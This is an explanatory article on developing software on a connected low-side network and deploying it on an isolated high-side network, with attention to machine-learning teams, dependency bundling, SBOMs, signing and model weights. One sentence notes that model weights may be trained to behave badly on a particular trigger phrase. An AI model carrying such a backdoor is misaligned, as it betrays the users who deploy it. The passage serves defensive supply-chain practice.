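# Moving code and results between low-side and high-side networks, and what the split would mean for machine-learning teams

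## What the low side and the high side are, and why work is split between them

Governments and some companies keep their most sensitive information on computer networks that have no ordinary connection to the internet. This makes it harder to write software for those networks, because programmers rely on online resources such as public code libraries and documentation. Intelligence and defense organizations therefore often split the work between two networks. Developers write and test a program on the low side, which is a connected, less sensitive network. Reviewers check a copy, and someone then moves it to the high side, an isolated, more sensitive network where it runs on the real data. Practitioners call this "develop low, deploy high", or "low-to-high" development. A proposed security standard for AI systems would divide an AI laboratory similarly, so the practice is also relevant to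 people who train machine-learning models.

### Security domains, networks and air gaps

The low side and the high side are both security domains. A security domain is a set of systems under one security policy and one level of sensitivity. NIST's *security domain*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, specifies that a single authority administers the domain. An Australian government entry, also titled *security domain*, defines the policy as covering the data's classification, who may receive it, and any special handling. Low and high are relative, so one network can be the high side of one transfer and the low side of another.

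Three US government networks illustrate this. Electronic Design's *Air-Gapped Networks (Part 2)* (2023), by an employee of the data-storage company DIGISTOR, describes them in order of sensitivity. NIPRNet carries unclassified information, some of it with restricted distribution, and gives users internet access. SIPRNet carries classified information up to Secret. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries Top Secret information and Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category with extra limits on who may see it. If a team writes a program on NIPRNet and runs it on SIPRNet, SIPRNet is the high side. If the team then moves the program to JWICS, SIPRNet is the low side for that move.

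Commercial cloud services for the US Department of Defense are divided in a similar way, under other names. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sorts them into Impact Levels by how sensitive the information is and how much harm its loss or corruption would do. Under DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), Impact Level 5 (IL5) is for unclassified national security systems and for controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection. Most military users reach it through NIPRNet, so a low side can hold sensitive information. Impact Level 6 (IL6) is for classified information up to Secret, and users reach it only over private SIPRNet connections or other approved circuits. The provider must dedicate separate infrastructure to IL6, but DISA expects that infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial service,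 so a program that a development team gets working on the low-side service has a fair chance of working on the high-side one. Anything above Secret falls under other policies.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks. Some engineers want the term to exclude automated transfer as well. Josefowitz (2022), *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a mailing-list exchange among people who write security rules for web certificates, discusses a definition in which data crosses "only manually, under human control". Many high sides have no air gap by that standard. SIPRNet and JWICS each connect many sites, and some organizations link their low and high sides with a cross-domain solution, an approved system that inspects data and passes it between security domains. "High side" is therefore the safer general term. It is used more loosely outside government. TechTarget's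 *air gapping* applies it to any system that requires a highly secured environment, such as critical infrastructure, and applies "low side" to any system that can stay connected.

### What can go wrong in each direction

The worry about moving a file to the high side is that it will do harm there. BAE Systems' *Helping Secure Government Organisations Establish Integrated Low-side/High-side Working Practices* (2020) is a white paper from a defense company that sells both transfer products and low-side development. The threats it lists include imported code that carries malware or creates weaknesses for an attacker to use later. A bug introduced by accident can also stop a high-side operation. The best-known deliberate case is Stuxnet, malware that attacked centrifuges in Iran. According to the reference entry *Air Gapping*, it came in on a USB drive, so the lack of a network connection did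 not keep it out. Sabotage of this kind also doesn't require a way to send data back out.

When a file moves from the high side to the low side, the concern is that it may contain secrets. Linnebur, Callsen and colleagues (2020) wrote *The Future of the IC Workplace* for MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. The paper considers how US intelligence agencies could do more work outside their secure facilities, and it names inadvertent disclosure as the primary risk. BAE Systems considers deliberate export a risk as well as accidental export. Nobody can recall a secret once it reaches the low side, whereas administrators can remove a bad package from the high side when they find it, although it may have done its damage by then.

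Computer scientists formalized the downward problem half a century ago. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, modeled a computer that many users share, each with a different clearance. They defined a compromise as unauthorized access to information, meaning access without the right clearance or without a need to know. The model that grew out of this report has two rules:

- No reading up: a program may not read data at a level above its own.
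- No writing down: a program may not write data to a level below its own.

The ban on writing down protects against programs that users wrongly trust. If an outsider plants hidden instructions in a useful tool and an analyst with a Secret clearance runs it, the tool can read the same Secret files as the analyst. If it could also write to an unclassified folder, the outsider could collect the secrets there. The ban prevents the tool from writing to that folder, whatever the analyst does or intends.

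Between two networks, the rules allow information to flow from the low side to the high side but never back. Anything a high-side program writes, even a single harmless number, counts as high-side material until someone with authority decides otherwise. But these rules protect only secrecy and don't stop a malicious file from moving up. Protecting the high side from corruption requires another rule that keeps untrusted low-side data out. An organization that enforced both kinds of rule without exception could move nothing between the networks. In practice, an authorized person or approved device makes each transfer as a controlled exception, following a set procedure.

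The two risks can also combine. A hostile program that gets into the high side could hide secrets in harmless-looking output, which someone may then carry down to the low side.

### Why teams write code on the low side

The case for splitting the work starts from a difference between code and data. Route Fifty's *Mind the development talent gap* (2021), an opinion piece from a contractor's point of view, says that the data is typically classified and the code is not. This is plausible for much software, since a program that reads, sorts or displays records can be ordinary even when the records are secret. BAE Systems allows for exceptions, and advises organizations to disguise or remove any program logic of a higher classification before giving material to a low-side team. It also recommends that experienced engineers with clearances and knowledge of the high-side mission decide what the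 low-side team may do.

People without clearances can write unclassified code, which matters because clearances are slow. Route Fifty puts the wait at up to two years for the highest levels. Nextgov's *DevSecOps*, a July 2020 opinion piece, gives a range from weeks to a year for government roles in general. (Its author, George Kamis, was chief technology officer for government markets at Forcepoint, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Forcepoint's George Kamis*. Forcepoint sells cross-domain products.) *3 strategies to power the national security workforce*, from the consulting firm and government contractor Booz Allen, points out that new staff can do unclassified work during the months they wait for a clearance. High-side employees must also work on site and live nearby, as BAE Systems notes, and this further shrinks the pool of people who can do the work.

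The other reason to work on the low side is access to tools. Developers there can install open-source libraries, rent cloud computers and use online development services. On an air-gapped system, TechTarget explains, administrators have to download and install each update by hand. Another option is to bring the tools to the high side. At an event covered in GovConWire's *Intel Community Making Historic Pivot Toward Unclassified Work* (2022), Kathy Talman of the software company Splunk recommended that vendors get their low-side tools certified for the high side. She conceded that certification brings "a little friction and some challenges".

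Splitting the work also has drawbacks. BAE Systems warns against relying entirely on low-side tests to protect the high side, and advises teams to repeat some of them on the high side before code goes into operation. Kriz observes in *Low-To-High-Side Development in The Public Sector* that organizations with similar but separately built environments often do the same work twice. He proposes using a single development platform on both sides. Kriz is an account manager at GitLab, which sells such a platform.

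Most people who argue for low-side development sell something it requires. Better evidence comes from two nonprofit research organizations, though both studied unclassified work in general rather than software in particular. In *Moving to the Unclassified*, Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues (2018) examined seven federal agencies for the RAND Corporation and interviewed staff at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery and maps. They concluded that intelligence agencies could benefit from doing some unclassified work outside secure facilities, and that current law did not forbid it. Linnebur and colleagues agreed, and also expected savings, partly because secure space costs roughly twice as much per square foot as ordinary offices. But Weinbaum and colleagues found that a move might cost money and would not always save any, and suggested that agencies base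 the decision on mission and continuity of operations. For software teams the RAND position seems safer, since an organization that splits its development pays for two environments and for the transfers between them.

### How the practice spread

In one sense, low-to-high development is as old as commercial software on classified networks. Kamis observes that Microsoft wrote Windows and Office in ordinary commercial settings long before anyone used the phrase, and that the Department of Defense then installed them on classified networks. Later, agencies and their contractors changed where they wrote their own programs. Kamis says they used to do this in classified environments. Kriz goes further and says that for decades public-sector development could happen only on site, which is surely too sweeping for the public sector as a whole.

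The change was under way before 2020. The RAND study appeared in April 2018, and in July 2020 Kamis cited Kessel Run, an Air Force software program, as one of the initiatives that had developed in an unclassified environment and then moved the result to a classified one. BAE Systems wrote that same year that government organizations had sought the division into a low and a high side "in recent years".

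The COVID-19 pandemic made the question urgent, because people could not safely fill secure facilities and could not take classified work home. According to Kriz, agencies either slowed development to what a reduced crew could do on site or moved it to the low side, and those already working on the low side kept going. Linnebur and colleagues report that in May 2020 the director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, told supervisors to find unclassified projects for every employee to fill 20 percent of the work schedule. BAE Systems says it helped triple the number of staff on low-side work with its government clients. By October 2022, GovConWire was writing of a "historic pivot" toward unclassified work in the intelligence agencies.

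Some of this was temporary. Kriz complains that, as the pandemic eased, some agencies pushed for a return to in-person work on the high side. None of these accounts gives the number of programs that work across the split, so the size of the lasting change is hard to judge. Transfer methods also lagged behind the enthusiasm for working this way. As late as June 2025, *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) reported that moving data between unclassified and classified systems had often meant burning CDs by hand, and announced a faster, approved route that DISA was opening to its customers.

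### One change to a data loader

In a hypothetical case, a team maintains a program that trains a machine-learning model on protected data. Its data loader reads records from storage, groups them into batches and passes them to the model. The loader is too slow to keep the training processors busy, so a researcher on the low side rewrites it to read several files at once. She tests the change on stand-in data, meaning synthetic or public data used in place of the protected records, but only a run on the high side will show whether it works on the real ones. She wants that run's loss curve, which plots the model's error during training, and any error messages.

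Three more terms describe what has to move. An artifact is anything that crosses as a unit, such as a source file, a software package or a report. Promotion means moving a reviewed artifact from the low side to the high side and installing it there. Release means moving reviewed information from the high side to the low side. The researcher's change may need all of the following crossings:

1. A description of the protected data comes down before she writes any code. Without the field names, file sizes and typical record lengths, her stand-in data will not resemble the real thing. The format may itself be sensitive, so the work can begin with a release.
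2. The changed source code goes up. It may be only fifty lines, which a reviewer can read.
3. Other software goes up with it if the new loader depends on anything that the high side lacks. This could be a newer version of one library or a whole container image, a file that holds a program together with everything it needs to run. Either may contain far more code than she wrote, most of it by strangers.
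4. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, go up if the run is to start from a model that the team trained on the low side.
5. The loss curve comes down. It is a short list of numbers and looks harmless, but a high-side program computed it from protected data.
6. The error messages come down. A message often quotes the file name or the record that caused the failure, so the line that would help her most may be the one that a reviewer has to remove.

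If the messages point to a mistake in the loader, she fixes it on the low side. The new version goes up through review again, followed by another run and another release.

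## Deciding which work to do on each side

The number of crossings the researcher needs depends on how her team divides its work between the two networks. The four main ways to divide it differ in what moves, how often it moves, and how much the low-side staff must know about the protected data.

### Four ways to divide the work

The traditional choice is to do everything on the high side. Developers write and test the program next to the real data, so they can read every error message in full, and nobody has to review results for release to a low-side team. The team still has to bring up outside software, but only when it needs a new library or a security update. This suits a small team with clearances whose code is sensitive, or whose bugs appear only on real records. Working this way tends to be slow. Nextgov credits Kessel Run, which develops in an unclassified environment, with cutting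 the Air Force's software development process from eight years to about four months. But initiatives like Kessel Run also built up in-house development teams, so the change of network probably explains only part of the speedup.

A team can instead write code on the low side and keep the data on the high side. The team sends up each version that needs to run on the real data, and the results and error messages come down after review. This works well when the code is unclassified and someone can describe the data closely enough for the team to build a stand-in dataset. BAE Systems extends the idea to programs that are only partly sensitive. Low-side teams build the ordinary components, and high-side engineers combine them with components that never leave the high side. A plug-in framework, meaning a main program with standard places to attach modules, lets those engineers add a classified module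 without rewriting the rest.

*The lowdown on low-side working* (Brown, 2021) gives a rare count of transfers from the low side to the high side. Brown works for BAE Systems, and the client he describes set out to expand its low-side work in September 2019. By June 2021, more than 220 teams were using at least one of the company's low-side services, and 13,000 transfers had been made to the high side, or about 59 per team. Since most teams joined partway through, a typical team probably sent something up several times a month. Some of those transfers may have been documents or planning records, which the transfer tool also carries.

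Larger organizations may run a full development pipeline on each side, meaning an automated series of steps that builds, tests and installs a program. Because the high side then has its own code repository and build servers, staff with clearances can fix a fault there without waiting for a new version from the low side. The U.S. Navy's pipeline, the Overmatch Software Armory, had run at two unclassified levels, IL4 and IL5, since 2018 when the Navy extended it to IL6 for Secret work. The DISA service that Mohseni describes uses a cross-domain solution to connect two "software factories", or shared sets of development tools, one at IL5 and one at IL6. Code and tests move to the high side with every version, perhaps daily. Fixes made on the high side have to be sent back to the low side, or the next low-side version may undo them. The arrangement is worthwhile when many teams make frequent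 changes, because they can share the cost of two sets of tools.

The last option is to treat the low-side program as a prototype and write the working version from scratch on the high side. The team moves a design document to the high side, perhaps once in a project, with little or no code. This makes sense if the prototype relies on cloud services that the high side lacks, or if the working version needs logic that the low-side staff aren't allowed to know. It also suits early research, where the team mainly wants to learn whether a method works. But the organization has to build the program twice, and testing the prototype reveals little about bugs in the rewrite.

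### When the code itself is sensitive

Writing code on the low side is safe only if the code contains no protected information. Numbers embedded in the code are one risk. For example, if a program discards radio signals below a certain strength, anyone who reads that threshold learns something about what the receiver can detect. Similarly, machine-learning programmers often write the average and spread of the training data into a data loader so that it can rescale each record, and those two figures are facts about the protected data. The usual remedy is to keep such values in a configuration file on the high side and use invented values in the low-side copy.

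Code that reads a file has to describe the file, so it may show where the records came from even if it contains no records. A field named after a satellite or an unusually precise timestamp could be enough. BAE Systems recommends "configuration-based data models", which would let a low-side team write code for generic fields while a high-side file maps them to the real ones. This helps less when the layout itself is distinctive, because the low-side team would need to know the layout to write a fast reader.

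Harmless parts can also become sensitive in combination, which US classification rules call compilation. Executive Order 13292, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that follows government secrecy, let officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they revealed "an additional association or relationship" that met the standards for classification and that the separate items did not reveal. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) replaced that order and kept the rule. According to a chapter on classification that the Federation hosts online, officials have sometimes classified lists of unclassified project titles because the lists showed trends in secret defense research. A code repository could have the same effect. A module that cleans up underwater recordings and one that sorts engine noises are each ordinary, but together they suggest what the customer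 is listening for.

The chapter raises two objections to the rule. An adversary can collect unclassified items as easily as an official can, so classifying the collection may protect nothing. Also, in many cases the compiled document merely made obvious some information that was already classified. The first objection is weaker for a private repository than for published material, because an outsider would have to break in, although that is easier on the low side. A team that reviews only individual changes could miss what the whole repository reveals, so someone with a clearance should reread it as it grows. BAE Systems likewise advises continuing oversight to keep low-side work from straying into more highly classified areas.

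### How OpenSAFELY uses stand-in data

Low-side developers need something to run their code on. The most fully documented example comes from medicine. OpenSAFELY is a platform for research on English patient records, and the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford develops it. The records are confidential rather than classified, but researchers face much the same restriction as a low-side team, because they write analyses for records that they cannot browse. The Bennett Institute (2025) and the platform's documentation describe the following steps:

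1. The researcher writes a dataset definition in ehrQL, a query language for health records. It specifies which patients to include and what to extract, such as the date of each patient's latest asthma prescription.
2. The researcher runs the definition on an ordinary computer, and ehrQL invents patients who fit it. It generates ten unless the researcher asks for more.
3. The researcher writes the analysis in a standard language such as Python or R and tests it on the invented patients.
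4. The code goes to GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (2023) record that the platform will run only code taken from there.
5. Inside the secure environment, the platform runs the code on real records. Reviewers check the output before anyone releases it.

According to OpenSAFELY's *How to use dummy data in an ehrQL dataset definition*, the same command produces invented data on the researcher's computer and real data in the secure environment. Nobody has to edit the code between the test and the real run, which removes one chance to introduce a mistake.

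Researchers can also supply their own stand-in data, as either a dummy dataset or dummy tables. A dummy dataset is a finished table of the kind the query would produce. It tests the analysis, and ehrQL checks its column names and data types, but it bypasses the extraction. Dummy tables imitate the underlying database, so ehrQL has to extract the dataset from them, which tests the query as well. Dummy tables are closer to what a data loader needs, because a loader reads the original files.

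The Bennett Institute's *How OpenSAFELY makes reproducible research easier* (2024) points out that the design also lets researchers share their code more easily, because nobody has to check it for confidential information. They developed it outside the secure environment, where it never ran on patient records. This reasoning applies only partly to classified work, because a developer who has never seen the protected data may still have been told about it and may write what they know into the code.

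### Bugs that stand-in data misses

Invented records are usually too tidy. OpenSAFELY's *What is dummy data?* warns that they may lack the impossible dates and missing values found in real records, and tells researchers to prepare for such cases anyway. OpenSAFELY's *Limitations of native ehrQL dummy data* gives more specific examples:

- Dates follow sensible rules. In the invented data a patient's stay at an address always begins before it ends. Real records may show the end first, or a stay that began before the patient was born.
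- Medical codes have the right format but may not exist. A filter that looks for real diagnoses will then find nothing, whether or not the programmer wrote it correctly.
- Relationships between variables are missing. Obesity and diabetes tend to occur together in real patients but not necessarily in invented ones, so a trend in the test output, or the absence of one, means nothing.

A test on ten invented patients also cannot show whether a program will run out of memory on millions of real ones, and OpenSAFELY warns that larger invented populations take longer to generate.

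The data loader could fail in similar ways. If the stand-in files are all intact and about the same length, the researcher won't discover that her code crashes on an empty record, or see what happens when it opens eight files at once and one holds a record a thousand times longer than the rest. The loss curve from her test is also a poor guide, since a model can learn easily from synthetic records and badly from real ones. The team can use each failure on the high side to improve the stand-in data, if a reviewer releases a description of the faulty record. The researcher can then invent a record with the same fault and keep it as a permanent test.

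### Matching the machines

Some faults depend on the computer rather than the data. To address this, the US nuclear weapons laboratories simulate weapons on a large classified supercomputer and keep smaller unclassified ones with the same architecture, meaning the same basic design of processors and connections. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Description of Facilities and Resources* gives peak speeds for two such families in petaflops (one petaflop is a million billion calculations per second).

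| Classified machine | Unclassified companion | Companion's speed relative to the classified machine |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, 2,790 petaflops | Tuolumne, 288 petaflops | About 10% |
| El Capitan, 2,790 petaflops | RZAdams, 32 petaflops | About 1% |
| Sierra, 125 petaflops | Lassen, 23 petaflops | About 18% |

Los Alamos has a similar pair, Crossroads and Rocinante. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2023) calls Rocinante a "mini-me" version of Crossroads and says it exists because code developers do some of their work in an unclassified environment. Livermore's companion systems have a broader purpose. Bronis de Supinski, chief technology officer of Livermore's computing center, said in Data Center Dynamics' *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to get 200 petaflops Tuolumne supercomputer* that El Capitan would work almost exclusively on the nuclear stockpile and that Tuolumne would serve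 a wider range of science. National security work and wider science can overlap. R&D World reported that scientists were developing a heart simulation on Vulcan, a smaller, unclassified version of the earlier Sequoia, and that the simulation's techniques were useful for Sequoia's national security work.

Livermore's programmers particularly needed matching hardware for El Capitan because it uses AMD processors, and they had tuned their programs for Sierra's NVIDIA processors. One of these programs, Ares, has about 5,000 loops and works with more than 60 libraries. *El Capitan Update* (Draeger, 2025) calls early hardware "critical" to the preparation. The teams worked on a series of small AMD systems from 2020, and in 2024 Tuolumne gave them their first access to more than a handful of nodes, the separate computers that make up a supercomputer. In December 2024, El Capitan itself was not yet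 on the classified network, and *Wrap up* (Salem, 2024) reported that it would join in mid-March 2025.

Auten and Epperly, in *The Road to El Capitan*, a collection of articles from Livermore, describe which problems staff could and could not find on smaller, early systems. Large programs often expose bugs in compilers, the tools that turn source code into instructions for the processor. John Gyllenhaal, who leads the compiler team for these machines, expected that programs that compiled on the early systems would also compile on El Capitan. It also helps to find compiler bugs on an unclassified machine, because staff must handle them carefully on classified systems, especially if the manufacturer has to help. But staff used most of the early systems to test communication on only one node or a few, and larger tests had to wait for El Capitan. Even a team with a perfect small copy of a system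 can miss faults that appear only at full scale.

### Matching the software

Identical processors are little help if the two sides run different software. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University, treats matching software as a general requirement. The SEI's *DSO Pipeline & Demo* (2023) pairs continuous delivery, or frequently releasing new software to test environments, with "parity" across environments. Without parity, a successful test shows only that the program works in the test environment.

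Isolation makes parity between the two sides harder to maintain. In a 2020 episode of SEI Podcasts, Hasan Yasar and Jose Morales discuss parity as one of the challenges of highly regulated environments, which include air-gapped facilities. They also discuss approvals and compliance. These problems are probably connected, because a low-side machine can install an update the day it appears, while the high-side machine has to wait for someone to approve it. A low-side team can avoid much of the trouble by developing on the versions the high side already has, even when newer ones are available.

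Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's machines are an example of how to keep the two sides matched. Tuolumne runs the same family of operating system that Auten and Epperly describe for El Capitan, and one user guide, the laboratory's *Using El Capitan Systems*, covers both machines and several of their smaller relatives. Livermore also planned to test system software updates on a small machine called Hetchy before installing them on El Capitan. Administrators at Los Alamos use a machine called Razorback, which ordinary users cannot reach, for the same purpose.

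### Choosing a division for the data loader

For the data loader, it makes sense to start by writing the code on the low side and keeping the data on the high side. The change is small, and it uses a standard technique, reading several files at once, that reveals nothing about the records. The team should first move any field names and rescaling values that came from the protected data into a high-side configuration file. Because the change is meant to improve speed, the researcher also needs a low-side machine with the same kind of storage and processors as the high side, though it can be much smaller. A laptop with a fast internal drive might show no improvement, or an improvement that disappears on the high side's shared storage.

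Other circumstances would favor a different division:

| Circumstances | Division of work | What crosses for the data loader |
|---|---|---|
| The file layout or the loader's logic is sensitive, and generic names cannot disguise it. | Everything high | Outside libraries go up when the loader needs them. The researcher must have a clearance, and she reads the loss curve and errors on the high side. |
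| The code is harmless, and stand-in files can imitate the real layout. | Code low, data high | The changed lines go up for each real run. The loss curve and error messages come down after review. |
| Several people change the training program every week, and some of them have clearances. | Full pipelines on both sides | Code and tests go up with each version. High-side staff repair urgent faults themselves and send the fixes down after review. |
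| The high side cannot accept the loader's dependencies, or the low-side team may not know the layout. | Low-side prototype, high-side rewrite | A short design note goes up once, and a high-side engineer writes the loader from it. |

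## Packaging code, dependencies and model weights for import

Suppose the researcher's new data loader works on her stand-in files but needs a parallel file-reading library that the high side lacks. On the low side, one command downloads the library and its dependencies from the internet. The high side has no internet connection, so the team must collect them all beforehand and send them up as a bundle. If any are missing, the loader won't run, and the team has to wait for another transfer.

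### Fixing versions and finding every dependency

The team first records the exact version of each package. Programmers usually give a range instead, such as "version 2.1 or later", and let the installer choose. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites earlier research in which most such ranges accepted new releases automatically, so two installations a week apart can produce different programs. A lockfile prevents this by recording one version of every package. Alternatively, the Python installers pip and uv can ignore anything uploaded after a chosen time. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), the same command then gives the same result six months later.

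Indirect dependencies, the packages that other packages need, come next. Data Safe Haven's *Managing allowlists* gives a small example from a secure research platform built by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. An administrator has to permit eight packages for a user to install three in the statistics language R, because the three depend on five others.

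An installer can generate the full list of required packages on the low side, but the list depends on the operating system, processor and Python version. A list made on a Mac laptop may omit files that a Linux server needs. Some programs also download files the first time they run, such as a vocabulary for splitting text into pieces, and no package list includes these.

### Container images and GPU drivers

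The team can send the packages as separate files or build them into a container image. Separate files are smaller and easier to review, but they depend on the software already installed on the high side. An image includes nearly everything the code needs, which for machine learning is a lot of software. NVIDIA's *PyTorch Release 26.04* describes an image that contains PyTorch, the framework many researchers use to write training programs, and CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on its graphics processors (GPUs). It also contains DALI, a data-loading library, and several tools for making models run faster.

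AWS's guide *Optimizing container images size* lists a PyTorch 2.7.1 image for running programs only at 3.03 GB, and one that adds compilers and other development tools at 6.66 GB. An image for vLLM, which runs trained language models, was 12.64 GB according to a forum question, *Current vLLM docker image size is 12.64Gb, how to reduce it?* The reply attributed the size to PyTorch, the CUDA libraries and support for many kinds of GPU. A team that knows which GPU the high side has can follow vLLM's build instructions to build an image for that GPU alone.

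A container image consists of layers, and if the high-side registry already has the lower layers, only the new ones have to be transferred. The researcher's change might add only a few megabytes to a base image that crossed months earlier. But a single layer can be too big for a registry to accept. An engineer reported on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's task tracker, that one 5.5 GB layer of a GPU image exceeded the limits of the foundation's registry. It's worth checking the limits of the high-side registry and the transfer system before building an image.

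The image leaves out the GPU driver, which belongs to the host computer's operating system. Alibaba Cloud's March 2026 training image requires driver 580 or later with CUDA 13.0, but accepts driver 575 with CUDA 12.8 (*training-nv-pytorch 26.03*, 2026). So a newer image may fail on a high-side machine with an old driver. Old software can also fail on new hardware. NVIDIA's Thor computer needs CUDA 13.0 or later, as a user learned in the support thread *PyTorch CUDA Incompatibility on NVIDIA Thor (L4T 38.4, CUDA 13)*.

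These versions change about every two months. NVIDIA's image moved from CUDA 13.1.1 in *PyTorch Release 26.02* to 13.2.1 in release 26.04 and 13.3.0 in *PyTorch Release 26.06*. A team can keep the parts compatible by fixing all their versions together. AWS's *Deep Learning OSS Nvidia Driver AMI GPU PyTorch 2.10 (Ubuntu 24.04) 20260418* (2026) is a complete machine image with fixed versions of the operating-system kernel, the GPU driver, the network driver and the tool that gives containers access to the GPU. A high-side team could occasionally import a whole image like this and bring in only its own code between those imports.

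### Listing and scanning the contents

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. The two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organizations updated their advice on what an SBOM should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) asks for each component's name, version, producer and license, and for indirect dependencies at every depth. It also asks whoever makes the list to note any information they don't have.

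The guidance on software bills of materials (SBOMs) is not legally binding and, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*, offers no way to detect omissions. Some organizations have stricter rules. In a memo on software development, the U.S. Army (2024) requires an SBOM for every run of a build pipeline.

The team then scans the bundle for malware and known vulnerabilities. The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Enterprise Container Hardening Guide 1.2* requires any application code or library to pass this scan before it goes into a container, unless someone reduces or accepts the risk.

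A clean scan doesn't rule out vulnerabilities, because a scanner that compares packages with published lists can't detect vulnerabilities that haven't been published. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) measured how long vulnerabilities stay unknown in npm, the public repository for JavaScript packages. The median time from the release of the first vulnerable version to publication of the vulnerability was about 71 months, or nearly six years. The figure could differ for Python, but the same limitation applies.

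Scanners also need version numbers to match components to vulnerabilities. Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn't Remove the Supply Chain* describes a scan of an open-source flight control program that found no problems in the components that ship. A third of those components had no usable version number, so the scanner could not have matched them. Sonatype sells package management software and has an interest in such examples, but its remedy is sensible. It recommends that the high side keep each SBOM and recheck it whenever a new vulnerability list arrives from the low side, because a package that looked harmless on arrival may turn out months later to need an urgent fix.

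### Hashing and signing the bundle

A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so staff on the high side can recompute the hash and compare it with the listed one to see whether the file arrived intact. This catches accidental changes, but an attacker who replaces the file can also replace the listed hash. To prevent that, the team signs the list of hashes with a private key, and the high side checks the signature with a matching public key that it received earlier. The team scans the bundle before signing and has to repeat both steps if anyone rebuilds it.

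A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is safe. AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* lists five attacks from 2025 and 2026 that spread through public packages, and notes that several of the malicious packages had valid attestations, which are signed statements about where a package came from. PyPI (2025), the main public repository for Python, reported that only 17% of the year's uploads included an attestation. The team's own signature therefore has to cover everything in the bundle, including third-party packages.

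An attacker could also tamper with the computer that builds the image. The Army memo recommends reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces an identical file. A team can then build the image on two separate machines and compare the hashes of the results. If the hashes differ, one of the machines may be compromised.

### Model weights and datasets

Teams can move publicly available models to the high side as well as their own weights. Sonatype points out that classified networks import these models because they cannot call a model that runs on a company's servers.

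The file format matters because opening some weight files can run code. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects. An attacker can add an instruction that starts another program when someone loads the file. Recent versions of PyTorch restrict what a pickle file may do by default, but older scripts can switch the restriction off. The safetensors format avoids the problem because it contains only a short description of the contents and the numbers themselves. Many open-weight models come in this format. vLLM (2025) names GPT-OSS, Qwen3, Mistral and Llama 3 as models it can load from safetensors files. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the team can open it on an isolated low-side machine, save it as safetensors and send the new copy to the high side.

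Some models need extra Python files to run, and those require the same review as any other code. The weights can also be dangerous in any format, because someone may have trained the model to behave badly when it sees a particular phrase.

An ordinary SBOM may leave out files that aren't code, so weights and datasets need their own entries. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for the SBOMs of AI systems. They include a hash of the weights, the model's version and producer, any earlier model it was derived from, and properties of the datasets. The hash is the most useful of these for a team working across two networks, because both sides can use it to confirm that they are discussing the same model.

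Weight files are often far larger than the software that runs them. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB, and one with a trillion takes up 2 TB. A checkpoint from which to resume training can be several times larger, since it also stores the optimizer's running averages. A text dataset of a trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, takes up about 4 TB. It makes sense to send such files rarely and separately from code, so that small code changes don't wait for them.

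### The offline test and the cost of a missing piece

Before sending the bundle, the team installs it on a low-side machine with the network disconnected. The machine should start from the same base image as the high side and contain nothing left over from earlier work. Otherwise the installer may use an old copy of a package that the bundle lacks, and the test will wrongly pass. The researcher then runs the loader on her stand-in data, because a program that installs correctly may still try to download something when it starts.

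Missing dependencies can add days to an import. Suppose a bundle needs 40 dependencies, each with an independent 1% chance of being missing. The chance that all 40 are present is 0.99^40, or about 67%. If each round of transfer and installation takes three days and every attempt has the same odds, the team will need an average of 1 ÷ 0.67, or about 1.5, rounds, which take about 4.5 days. About one time in nine, it will need at least three rounds, or nine days.

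Assuming equal odds for each attempt is a little pessimistic, because a team would normally add the missing package and keep the rest. If each failure reveals one missing package, the average is 1 + (40 × 0.01) = 1.4 rounds, or 4.2 days. The number of dependencies matters more. With 200, the first bundle is complete only 13% of the time, and even a team that repairs its bundle after each failure needs three rounds on average.

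If the offline test catches nine omissions out of ten, the chance that any given dependency is missing falls from 1% to 0.1%, and a bundle of 40 dependencies is complete 96% of the time. Real omissions tend to come in groups, for example when someone makes the dependency list for the wrong operating system. An offline test is good at catching these grouped omissions.

### Mirrors and proxies

An organization can avoid much of this bundling by giving the high side its own package mirror or registry proxy. A mirror is a stored copy of a public repository, and a registry proxy fetches packages from the internet on request and keeps copies. A mirror may hold the whole repository, only an approved subset, or only packages older than a set age.

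| Method | Security | Freshness | Labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mirror | Needs no live connection, but copies any malware that is in the public repository at the time. | As recent as the last update | Little work per package, but large storage and long copying times |
| Delayed mirror | Avoids most malware that others find during the delay. | Behind by the length of the delay, with exceptions for urgent fixes | Slightly more than a full mirror, since someone has to decide on exceptions |
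| Approved subset | Admits the fewest unknown packages. | Approved packages can be recent, but new ones wait for a decision. | The most, because someone reviews each request |
| Live registry proxy | Keeps a network path open, so safety depends on the proxy. | Immediate | The least |

A full mirror of PyPI is large but manageable. It totaled 43.6 TB in August 2026, according to PyPI's statistics page, including 271.4 GB for all releases of PyTorch. The total also includes 1.2 TB for two sets of TensorFlow test builds, which most organizations could leave out.

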